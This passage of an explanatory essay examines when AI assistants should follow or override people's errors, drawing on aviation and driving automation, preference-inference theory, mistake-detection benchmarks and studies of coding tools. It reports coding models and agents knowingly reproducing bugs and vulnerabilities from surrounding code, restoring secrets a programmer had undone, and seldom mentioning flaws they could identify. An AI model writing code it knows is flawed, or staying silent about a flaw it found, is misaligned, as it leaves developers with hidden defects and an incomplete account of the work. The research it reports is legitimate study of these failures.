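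Supporters of fixed limits can reply that MCAS broke the rules that make overriding acceptable. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first and have the system switch itself off when it can't verify its sensors. MCAS did not compare its two sensors, acted repeatedly, and could eventually move the tail too far for the pilots to counter with the column. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling back on the column.

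That reply defends Auto GCAS well, but it only partly defends the general view. Boeing's engineers also believed that their system would act rarely and safely. During development they raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in a single activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An override is therefore acceptable only if its designers have considered what it will do when its measurement is wrong, and if the person can still overrule it.

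### Rolling stops

In February 2022, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published Tesla's recall of up to 53,822 cars over a different failure. The cars' driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, had an optional feature that let them roll through some junctions where every driver has to stop. Tesla removed the feature with a software update and reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

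Many human drivers make rolling stops. In Reason's terms, these are violations, because the driver chooses not to stop when the road looks clear. Tesla had built the same judgment into its software as a set of limits. The car could roll through at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

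A rule that prohibits only imminent danger would allow this feature, because the car is not about to hit anyone when no one else is near the junction. The regulator was concerned that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. The law requires a full stop partly because a driver, or a camera, may have missed someone.

A fixed safety limit determines when an assistant must stop following a person, but not which habits it should copy the rest of the time. A driver who rolls through a junction makes one decision and is responsible for it, while a company that copies the habit into its software makes that decision for thousands of cars, in places its engineers have never seen. Supporters of fixed limits therefore need a second rule for what the system does on its own initiative, and this rule will often have to be stricter than the one for overriding a person.

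### Why code and forms are different

The systems that work well share three conditions. The danger is something the system can measure, it is seconds away, and one action is known to make things safer. Code and forms rarely meet all of these conditions:

| Situation | Can the system measure the danger? | Time before harm | Known safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator pressed in front of a wall | Yes, by distance | About a second | Limit the acceleration |
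| F-16 diving at the ground | Yes, from its path and a terrain map | Seconds | Roll level and climb |
| Gross pay in the net pay box | No, the same figure may be right | Hours or days | None, unless the assistant knows the deductions |
| Free-shipping threshold changed from 100 to 50 | No, the shop may have a new policy | Until the code goes live | None, since changing it back may be wrong |

A wall is an obstacle whatever the driver believes, but an AI assistant cannot tell from the code alone whether the shop's managers chose 50.

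The lack of time pressure matters just as much. An applicant who is still filling in a form can answer a question, so asking them is better than overriding them. An assistant that takes over a form while the applicant is away can't ask right then, but it can usually leave the form open until they return.

Some data entry does come close to meeting the conditions. Hospitals use drug pumps with a *hard limit*, a dose above which the pump will not run even if the nurse confirms it. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 may exceed it, and too much of some drugs can kill a patient within minutes. For less extreme doses, the same pumps can have a *soft limit*, which triggers a warning the nurse can override. A hard limit works because pharmacists can set a maximum in advance without knowing what each patient needs.

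The pump blocks the dose but doesn't choose another one, because it has no record of which dose the doctor ordered. Software can likewise block a payment above an agreed amount or a command that would delete a company's live database. Blocking is usually safe, and it doesn't require knowing what the person meant. No such limit would catch the pay-box error, because a gross salary is an ordinary number to find in a net pay box.

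## Can an assistant tell a mistake from a choice?

Supporters of following think an assistant usually can't tell an error from a deliberate choice, while supporters of goal inference think it often can. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that supporters of following are right when the assistant has only the person's behaviour to go on.

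"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person in two parts. The *reward* is how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour, one possible planner produces it whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

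Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob's cards are probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that his cards are stronger. If Bob's cards turn out to be weaker, calling was a good choice in the first case and a mistake in the second, even though Alice did the same thing in both.

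The noisy-rational formula used earlier has the same ambiguity, because it depends only on V/β. If we change the sign of both V and β, every probability stays the same. A negative β describes someone who picks worse actions more often than better ones. In the example with a cup on the left and a block on the right, at least three explanations fit the same pushes:

| What the person wants | How they choose | How often they push left |
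|---|---|---|
| The cup | Usually pick the better push | 88% |
| The block | Usually pick the worse push | 88% |
| Neither | Push left out of habit | 88% |

Even after a thousand more pushes, the observer would have no more reason to prefer one row to another than at the start.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the second row, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Two minus signs are enough to turn the first row into the second, so the programs are about equally long. The third row is among the shortest explanations possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's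 social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a preference for short explanations would favour the wrong ones, which they support with arguments but do not prove.

People still judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An assistant needs such assumptions too. If it assumes that people usually push towards what they want, it can dismiss the second row.

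However, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that an observer who assumes an incorrect model of behaviour will almost always infer the wrong reward. The observer can instead learn the model from data, but that requires examples in which someone already knows what the person wanted.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

If outside information settles either what a person wants or what they believe, their behaviour can reveal the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, describes a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how well each serve would work. This was possible because the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Without such assumptions, a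 problem with ten situations and two actions in each has 211 unknown quantities, and perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only ten numbers.

A stated task also helps an assistant tell a mistake from a choice. If a user asks a coding agent to raise the free-shipping threshold and then types a lower number, either the request or the number must be wrong. The mistake might be in the request, because people also make mistakes when they describe what they want.

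Tests compare the work with a standard someone set earlier. If a test expects free shipping at 100, it will fail after the user changes the threshold to 50. The failure reveals a conflict, but the test may be out of date.

Self-correction is better evidence because it comes from the person. Someone who types 50, deletes it and types 500 probably didn't want 50. But an assistant has to wait to see the correction, and it can't help in the meantime.

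A person's history makes slips easier to find, because it shows what is normal for them and a slip usually breaks the pattern. The history is less useful for finding mistakes, because someone with a false belief may have made the same mistake every time. Watching the person in different circumstances can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can work out what someone values by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. But the proof assumes that people choose according to a known model, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

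Doubtful cases reveal more about which kind of error a person would rather risk than clear cases do, because almost everyone decides clear cases the same way, whatever they value. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, for certain yes-or-no decisions, an observer can learn exactly how someone weighs the two kinds of error, even if that person doesn't decide optimally.

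Rules provide a standard when nobody has stated a task. A form's instructions explain what belongs in the net pay box, and a road sign gives the speed limit. But people also break rules knowingly, so a broken rule doesn't show that the person made an error.

Finally, the assistant can ask the person. As explained earlier, asking "Did you mean to do that?" catches slips but not mistakes. Asking about the underlying fact can catch both.

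The kinds of evidence available depend on the assistant:

| Evidence | Code completion | Coding agent | Car with shared control | Agent finishing a form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated task | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes a destination | Often just a request to finish |
| Tests | No time to run them | Yes, if the project has them | None | The form's own checks |
| Self-correction | Only in tools that record recent edits | Yes, if the agent rereads the files | Within seconds | None after the person leaves |
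| History | The surrounding code | Earlier versions of the project | Perhaps the driver's habits | Often none |
| Rules | The programming language | The team's written rules | Traffic law and signs | The form's instructions |
| Asking | Only by making a suggestion | Yes | Rarely enough time | Yes, if the person is available |

A coding agent has the most evidence for telling a mistake from a choice. The task is harder for an agent finishing a form, because it often takes over after the person has left, when the best evidence is no longer available.

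### Models of people who make mistakes

The noisy-rational model treats every error as random, but many human errors are systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and their weakness for immediate rewards. It multiplies the value of a reward that is d days away by

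1 / (1 + kd)

where k is how strongly the person discounts the future. With k at 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the values are 3.44 and 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they will change their mind and take the $100.

In the paper's main example, someone heading to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop and goes in. On another day, the same person takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. They eat donuts on two of three trips, so someone who only counted meals would conclude that they prefer donuts. The model instead gave a 59% chance that they prefer the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips agreed, though both figures are close to an even split.

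Background information changed how people explained the same routes. Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants the person's earlier trips to the café and told them that the person knew the area. These participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, without this information, more often mentioned a preference or a false belief. For example, the person on the longer route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

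Poor planning produces another kind of systematic error. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who thinks a few steps ahead, acts, then plans again. One of their tests uses a maze with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. A person who wants the red gem might use their only key on the first door and then get stuck at a second. A noisy-rational model then puts more weight on a gem the person can still reach. In the new model, a person who wants the red gem but hasn't thought far enough ahead would open the first door.

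In a pilot with eight people, the new model's guesses about goals correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-rational model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on maze routes and block-stacking sequences produced by five people. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time with the blocks, which had five. But the model always had a complete list of possible goals, which an assistant rarely has.

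*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of error. One is temporary confusion about the goal, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks spells "paer". The other is an unintended action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

They then compared the model with human observers. Eighteen people watched 16 animations of the maze, and 27 others watched 10 animations of block stacking. Each animation paused at set points so participants could select the goal or goals they thought most likely. The model's guesses correlated with the average human guess at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. When the blocks spelled "paer", both the participants and the model favoured "pear", while a noisy-rational model favoured "reap", which took fewer moves to reach.

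After each of the last two animations, Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether a mistake had occurred:

| | Maze | Block stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a mistake when there was one | 81% | 70% |
| Correctly reported no mistake when there was none | 100% | 100% |

When the mistake was an unintended action, participants identified it only 20% of the time. People can therefore work out someone's goal without being able to say what that person did wrong. An assistant with the same weakness could help someone towards their goal but would struggle to write a useful flag, which has to point to a particular action.

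The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that people can tell a mistake from a choice. The table is based on about 90 answers, two per person. More importantly, participants knew all the possible goals, and no character had a hidden reason for a strange move. The experiment tested whether people notice an action that serves none of the goals they know about, which is easier than recognizing that a choice only looks like a mistake.

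### Tests on video

Most recent tests of whether AI can recognise human mistakes use video of people cooking or assembling things. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026), a model receives a written recipe and follows the video as it unfolds. It starts with five seconds of video and adds more until it detects a completed action, which it then classifies. Sweetening tea with sugar instead of honey is a "modification", and pouring water into the wrong bowl is a "slip".

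The dataset has 389 videos of five recipes. Feldman and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of mistakes a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A model that made all its judgments in one step scored 84.1% for detecting mistakes, and a chain of separate components scored 80.7%. For slips alone, the scores were 56.4% and 37.5%, though the test set probably contained only about 20 slips. An F1 score also doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get.

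Feldman and colleagues define a slip by its result, as an action that fails to achieve the purpose of the step and needs repair. Norman's definition depends on intention, which the camera can't record. An assistant with the recipe can tell that the cook used sugar instead of honey, but not whether the cook misread the recipe, ran out of honey or prefers sugar.

General-purpose models can detect some mistakes without special training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) gave a complete video and a numbered list of steps to a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. On the same five recipes, its F1 score was 41.0%, compared with 39.0% for the best system trained on the task. On CaptainCook4D, a more varied set of 24 recipes, it scored 17.9%. These scores are averages over types of step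 or error, so they can't be compared with the 84.1% above.

Ozsoy and colleagues also tried asking the model to rate its confidence, but the ratings weren't good enough to use. They instead estimated the probability of a mistake by running the model several times and counting how often it reported one. An assistant needs this probability because the thresholds for flagging and correcting depend on it.

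In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) limited how many false alarms each system could raise per minute, then counted how many mistakes it caught. They also tested simple rules that used only the elapsed time or the number of steps so far, without the video. One of their datasets, HoloAssist, is the collection of coached tasks described earlier.

| False alarms allowed per minute | CaptainCook4D: PROVIA | CaptainCook4D: best rule without video | HoloAssist: PROVIA | HoloAssist: best rule without video |
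|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 53.2% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| 1.0 | 83.9% | 82.6% | 21.0% | 13.9% |

When allowed one false alarm every ten minutes, PROVIA caught about one in six cooking mistakes and one in 29 HoloAssist mistakes. When allowed one every minute, it caught most of the cooking mistakes, but so did a rule that only counted steps. Almost a third of the steps in those cooking videos were mistakes, so frequent alarms were bound to catch many of them. PROVIA uses a small image model and no language model, so these figures probably understate what the best current systems could do.

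The comparison with blind rules also casts doubt on earlier results. Previous tests cut each video at its first mistake and treated the system's last detected step as the alarm. Wen and colleagues showed that a rule that didn't use the video could get a perfect score on these tests, while a published system had scored 54% and 47%. They also note that CaptainCook4D includes deliberate errors as well as natural ones. A system gets credit for detecting a mistake even when it flags something the cook did on purpose.

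These tests depend on someone else's account of the correct procedure. In *IndEgo* (2025), a set of industrial tasks, the prompts even describe the expected action and the common mistakes, so the model only has to check the video against the description. For loading a trolley, one prompt includes the instruction to open the hatch at both ends, and another lists forgetting to open it as a common mistake.

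A stated goal also helps when the evidence is text. In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model operate phone apps and judge at each step whether it had made a mistake it hadn't yet corrected. Its judgments were right 76.8% of the time across 40 tasks. But the model was assessing its own work on a task it had been given, so it never had to consider whether someone else had a good reason for an odd action.

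### When watching is enough

An assistant can often tell a slip from a choice by watching the person, because slips are occasional and choices tend to repeat. But if the person makes the same mistake consistently, watching may never be enough to tell it from a choice. The pay-box example shows the difference.

Suppose, as before, that 1% of applicants have no deductions, so gross pay is the right entry for them. Another 1% of those with deductions think "net" means "before tax" and enter gross pay every time. Everyone else enters it by accident on 3% of forms, and each accident is independent of the last. An assistant then sees the same applicant enter gross pay in the net pay box on one form after another:

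| Forms in a row with gross pay in the net pay box | Slip | Misunderstands "net" | Has no deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 50% | 50% |

A second form with the same entry makes a slip unlikely. More forms won't help the assistant tell whether the applicant misunderstands the word or has no deductions, because the entry would be the same in both cases. A better model of human error wouldn't help either, since it would predict that same entry for both applicants.

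A payslip that shows tax taken off, or asking the applicant whether anything comes out of their pay before they receive it, would settle the matter.

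## How coding assistants repeat errors already in the code

A coding assistant may be able to tell that a line is wrong and still copy it, partly because of how developers train its language model. The model first learns to predict the next *token*, a short piece of text such as a word or a plus sign, across a vast collection of existing code. It scores well by predicting what programmers wrote, whether or not the code was correct.

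A file with one carelessly written function is more likely than most to contain another, because the same hurried or inexperienced person often wrote both. A model that predicts code well will therefore assign a higher probability to further flaws after seeing one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that careless programmers wrote 20% of the files in the training data and get one function in five wrong. Careful programmers wrote the rest and get one in fifty wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the next function in a file is flawed:

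| Functions in the file so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance that the next function is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.6% |
| Three sound ones | 12% | 4.2% |
| One flawed one | 71% | 14.9% |
| Three flawed ones | 99.6% | 19.9% |

A robot arm can use the same rule to infer whether someone wants the cup or the block. Here, the model uses it to infer what kind of programmer wrote the file. It then writes what that programmer would probably have written next, and no part of the calculation represents what the user wants.

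A model that predicts code better can write more flawed code in bad files and less in good ones. A model too weak to detect the flaws would write a flawed function 5.6% of the time in every file. A model that detects them would write one about 20% of the time after three flawed functions and 4% of the time after three sound ones.

### The Codex test

In 2021, OpenAI tested Codex, an early model for writing code, for this behaviour. The researchers took 158 short programming problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. Before each problem, they showed Codex three other problems with solutions, either all correct or all subtly wrong. The wrong solutions contained common errors, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a single character, and often still ran.

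Codex wrote worse code after wrong solutions than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

The researchers argued that Codex was misaligned and not just incapable. They defined a model as misaligned if it doesn't produce the output the user would prefer, even though it can produce that output and can tell that the user wants it. Codex was able to write better code, because it did so after correct examples. To show that it could also tell what the user wanted, the researchers assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise an instruction to write correct code, which is plausible but which they didn't test.

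The researchers also considered whether the wrong solutions were so unlike the training data that the model wrote bad code because the input was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating the errors. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because the GitHub code they had trained Codex on contains plenty of poor work and they had chosen errors that are common in it.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) later classed the Codex result as *unwanted imitation*, in which a model reproduces patterns from its training data that its users don't want. McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code overall, even after flawed examples. A programmer with buggy code was better off with a larger model, although it fell further short of what it could do than a smaller model did.

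The same paper describes the opposite failure, which in a shadowing assistant would be a false correction. In one test, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including one that misspelt "priors" as "prios". Larger models were more likely to correct the spelling, and this trend was stronger in two families of models further trained to be more helpful.

Both failures can come from prediction. Most published text spells "priors" correctly, so the correct spelling is the most likely next word, but a bug in one function makes a bug in the next more likely. A model that only predicts will follow or correct a person depending on which is more common in that kind of text.

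### Completing code with a potential bug

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied the simplest kind of shadowing, in which a model finishes code that someone else began. They started with the opening of a program and an ending that makes it work. A *potential bug* is a small change to the opening that makes that ending fail. The bug is only potential because a different ending might still work.

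One example from Dinh and colleagues is a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct opening adds each transaction to the balance with `+=`, while the flawed one subtracts it with `-=`. After deposits of 1 and 2, the flawed balance is −3, so the usual ending wrongly reports an overdraft. The model they tested wrote a different ending for the flawed version, but that ending was also wrong.

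The function can still be finished correctly. With `-=`, the variable holds the amount the customer owes, so the function only has to check whether it rises above zero. A programmer might have typed `-=` on purpose to track the debt. The opening alone doesn't show whether the programmer meant to do this, but an ending that fits `-=` would be correct either way.

Dinh and colleagues built 1,896 cases like this by reversing operators in solved problems. CodeGen-2B-mono, a small model, produced a working program 54.9% of the time from the correct opening and 3.1% of the time from the flawed one. Given only the problem description, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, so the flawed opening left it worse off than having no code at all. A good assistant would treat the programmer's attempt as a hint and, at worst, ignore it.

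Some of that loss comes from the setup rather than from imitation, because the model could only add text after the flaw, and some openings are very hard to correct that way.

One remedy in the study looks for a suspicious line and rewrites it before continuing. Each token's score is the probability the model gives its preferred token minus the probability it gives the token in the code. If the code has `-=`, which the model gives a 5% chance, and the model's preferred token is `+=` at 90%, the score is 0.85. A second model then rewrites the line with the highest score. This raised the success rate to 24.9%, less than half of what the model achieved when the opening code was correct. The score measures only how unusual a line is, so the method would flag unusual but deliberate lines as readily as mistakes.

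Dinh and colleagues also tested real errors, taken from rejected entries to programming contests, and the results were no better. The same model's success rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%. Rewriting the suspicious line raised the rate to 7.2%, but deleting the programmer's code raised it further, to 8.6%.

Those models are long out of date, but a person's errors can hold newer ones back too. Stoica and Rebedea (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family buggy entries from a contest site. The models solved more problems when they could start over than when they had to patch the entry, even when the entry was close to working. They also tended to change more lines than the programmers had needed to fix their own code.

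*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested how models handle errors that appear when someone moves code into a project it doesn't quite fit. These errors reduced the share of tasks that models solved at the first attempt by about 23% on average. The models were better at fixing errors they could find from the code alone. This suggests they may struggle with cases like the free-shipping threshold, where the code looks fine and the relevant fact is somewhere else.

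*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports another well-known result that is easy to mistake for copying. Guo and colleagues took 546 real faults from open-source Java projects, gave seven models only the code before each faulty line, and compared the line each model wrote with the original fault and the developers' later fix. The models' lines resembled the fault about as often as they resembled the fix. The paper reports that 44.44% of the faulty lines the models wrote were identical to the historical bug, although the counts in its results come to about 40%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 82.61%.

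In this test, the prefix did not contain the fault, so the models could not have copied it from there. In one case, the original developer had used an object called `p1` where the code needed `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same error. Guo and colleagues think the models memorised faulty versions of the code, which remain in public project histories after developers fix them. Models may also make these errors for the same reasons programmers do. The researchers found similar patterns with faults from 2021 to 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, and this supports the second explanation. Under either explanation, the assistant may introduce an error even when the user's own code is correct.

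### Edits the programmer has taken back

Tools that suggest the next edit have more to copy from than completion tools do. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tab, Tab, Bug* that the record of recent edits these tools keep includes text the programmer has removed with undo.

Undoing an edit is about the clearest sign a programmer can give that they don't want it. In one set of tests, a programmer typed a password or similar secret into the code and immediately undid the edit. Zeta, the open model used in the Zed editor, suggested putting the secret back in all 100 runs. Four commercial editors did so in 90% of trials. A tool that records edits could learn from these corrections, but these tools treated the deleted text as a sign of what the programmer wanted.

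Assistants copied less consistently from edits that the programmer had kept. Lyu and colleagues put an unsafe way of building database queries in the recent edits, while the code around the cursor used a safe one. Zeta repeated the unsafe way in 33% of trials, and Cursor, Copilot and Trae did so in 70% to 80%. The Zed editor never did, so using edit history doesn't always lead to this kind of copying.

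The tools also copied safe edits into places where they were unsafe. After a programmer added a line that logged a harmless value, Zeta suggested an unsafe logging line, such as one that recorded a password, in 82% of runs, and the commercial editors did so in 87.5%. The tools often failed to repeat corrections. After a programmer fixed one of several identical flaws, Zeta's suggestions skipped other copies 90% of the time, and those of the commercial editors did so 52.5% of the time.

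Averaged over twelve kinds of risk, 74.44% of Zeta's suggestions and 77.92% of the commercial editors' were insecure. Lyu and colleagues designed every case to invite a flaw, so these averages do not describe ordinary programming. The averages also include errors that the models make without a bad example. Zeta chose weak encryption or similar methods in 90% of runs when the surrounding code gave no hint which method to use.

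Programmers also disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put flawed commented-out code near a gap that Copilot or Cursor had to fill. Both tools then wrote more flawed code. They could complete the flaw even when the researchers cut off the second half of the comment, so they were not simply copying text. Labeling the comment "Vulnerable" made little difference, and telling the tools to ignore it reduced defects by at most 21.84%. The tools used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded.

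All these suggestions take effect only if the programmer accepts them, but this protects only programmers who check them first. In a survey of 269 developers by Lyu and colleagues, 81.1% had seen insecure suggestions from such tools, but only 12.3% explicitly checked suggestions for security.

### Coding agents in insecure projects

An agent might be much less suggestible than a completion tool because it chooses which files to read, can run its code and gets far more computation. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this at ETH Zurich with recent agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave an agent the same task in two versions of a project. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and in the other it contained a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could exploit. The vulnerabilities were there before the agent started,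 so the study does not cover errors that a user introduces while the agent is working.

The first set-up had 96 tasks in which an agent added a new web application to a project that already contained others. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, and the agent had no need to read them. A result counted as a success if the application worked and withstood a set of prepared attacks. Across Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, insecure existing applications lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty project, while secure ones raised it by an average of 4.4 points.

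The second set-up was closer to everyday work. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where developers had once made a memory-handling error, removed the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it. Typically, the code needed a *bounds check*, which makes sure data fits in the space set aside for it. The researchers prepared two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the check and one where it didn't. They then ran the finished program on an input known to crash it if the flaw was present.

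Five agents took part, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their success rates were on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure projects than in the secure ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 91% in the secure projects and 42% in the insecure ones.

Memory of the training data can't easily explain this gap, because only the neighbouring code differed between the two versions of a task. The agents may well have seen the original projects in training, and 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records include a mention of recalling the code, but the model could recall the same code in both versions.

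The 35.4 points combine the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code, because these tasks had no neutral version to compare with. In the web tasks, where the researchers could separate the two, the help was slightly larger. Sun and colleagues also selected the 20 tasks because each had similar code elsewhere in the project, so the result shows how strongly agents can copy when they have relevant code to copy, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

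The agents mostly copied vulnerabilities that applied to their own task. When the neighbouring applications had other kinds of vulnerability, the effects were small and inconsistent, even when the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have been using similar code as a template rather than imitating a careless programmer, who would make other kinds of error too. The original Codex did worse after errors in unrelated problems, so this general tendency may have faded as developers added later stages of training. The ETH study covered only security, though, so it can't rule out that flawed neighbouring code makes agents' work worse in other ways.

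### What instructions change

Agents also copy because people ask them to. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has recommended telling the company's coding agent to follow a project's existing patterns and conventions, with the instruction "if you must diverge, state why." This is sensible for names and formatting, but an agent can mistake a missing bounds check for a convention if the check is missing everywhere.

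Sun and colleagues tried several instructions on the C and C++ tasks. The ranges show the gap in success between secure and insecure projects, from the least affected agent to the most affected:

| Instruction to the agent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 |

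The security reminder helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

In the web tasks, a warning about bugs in existing code made the agents copy less of everything. Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, it reduced both the harm from insecure code nearby and the benefit from secure code. Compared with no instruction, it removed the harm for Claude Opus 5 but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these prompts got an agent to keep the good patterns and leave out the bad ones.

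### Recognising the flaw afterwards

The agents could usually recognize the bad patterns they had failed to leave out. Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable code that three agents had written in the insecure projects and continued each conversation in two separate ways. In one, they asked the agent to review its work for bugs, and on average the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In the other, they asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

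A model's explanation of a choice it has already made is weak evidence of what caused that choice, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Here the explanation agrees with the experiment, in which changing the neighbouring code changed the result.

These findings also strengthen the argument OpenAI's researchers made about Codex. They had to assume that their model could tell when a user wanted correct code. The newer agents could often identify the exact flaw, and they wrote secure code much more often when the surrounding code was secure. The agents therefore had the knowledge to avoid many of these flaws but didn't use it while writing.

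The agents rarely volunteered that knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases where its code was vulnerable, and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three agents never did.

### When copying is worth it

One argument for following existing code is that copying spreads good work as well as bad. In the web tasks, secure neighbouring code helped agents that hadn't been told to look at it, and an assistant that distrusted all existing code would lose that benefit. If each project's neighbouring code were either all secure or all insecure, and the average effects held, copying would improve security overall when more than 3.4 / (3.4 + 4.4), or about 44%, of projects were secure.

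But the case for following the person assumes they made a decision, and few people decide to leave out a bounds check. The developer who asks for a new function may never have read the old one. Consistency is also worth less here than for a clumsy variable name, because a developer can search for a name and change it everywhere but can't easily search for a missing check. Each copy also gives the next agent another bad example. Under instructions to follow the existing style, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one. Sun and colleagues tested only a single step, so nobody yet knows how quickly flaws would build up over years of such work.

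This case is easier than the pay box for those who want an assistant to act on what the person meant. The developer almost certainly doesn't want a program that crashes or leaks data, and an agent can write the new function securely without changing anything the developer wrote. The old function is harder, because repairing it without being asked would go beyond the request, which developers often object to, but saying nothing would leave the developer with a flaw the agent had found.

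A fixed limit would catch only some of these errors. A tool could refuse to suggest a password that the programmer has just deleted, because it can recognise the exact text and blocking it does almost no harm. Missing checks are harder to block. Sun and colleagues could detect the ones in their study because they already had an input that crashed the program, which a developer writing new code seldom has.

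The agent can deal with both functions by writing the new one securely and telling the developer that the old one has the weakness. This takes one sentence at the end of a job and doesn't interrupt anyone. OpenAI's recommended instructions discourage agents from ending their turn with questions unless they are truly blocked, but a closing note isn't a question. However, the instructions call for an explanation only when the agent departs from existing patterns, so they don't call for one when it copies a vulnerability.

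Sun and colleagues suggest changing training and adding a review before the agent finishes, which could prompt that note. But they asked for reviews only of vulnerable code, so they don't know how often the agents would report a flaw in sound code. When errors are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms could make most of the warnings wrong.

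## How coding agents respond when the user introduces the error

When a user introduces an error while an agent is working on the code, the agent has more information for detecting it than it would for an older error. It has the written task, it may have read the file before the change, and it can run the tests. But the user is also present and may insist that the change is right.

Researchers have deliberately had the user make mistakes and counted how many tasks coding agents still finish, to test whether the agents do better by following the user or departing from them.

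### Making the user wrong on purpose

SWE-Touch (Tan et al., August 2026) used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task has a bug report and tests that a correct repair must pass. Three models first worked on every task alone. The researchers then looked for lines that all three had edited or, failing that, had read, because the repair probably has to happen near those lines.

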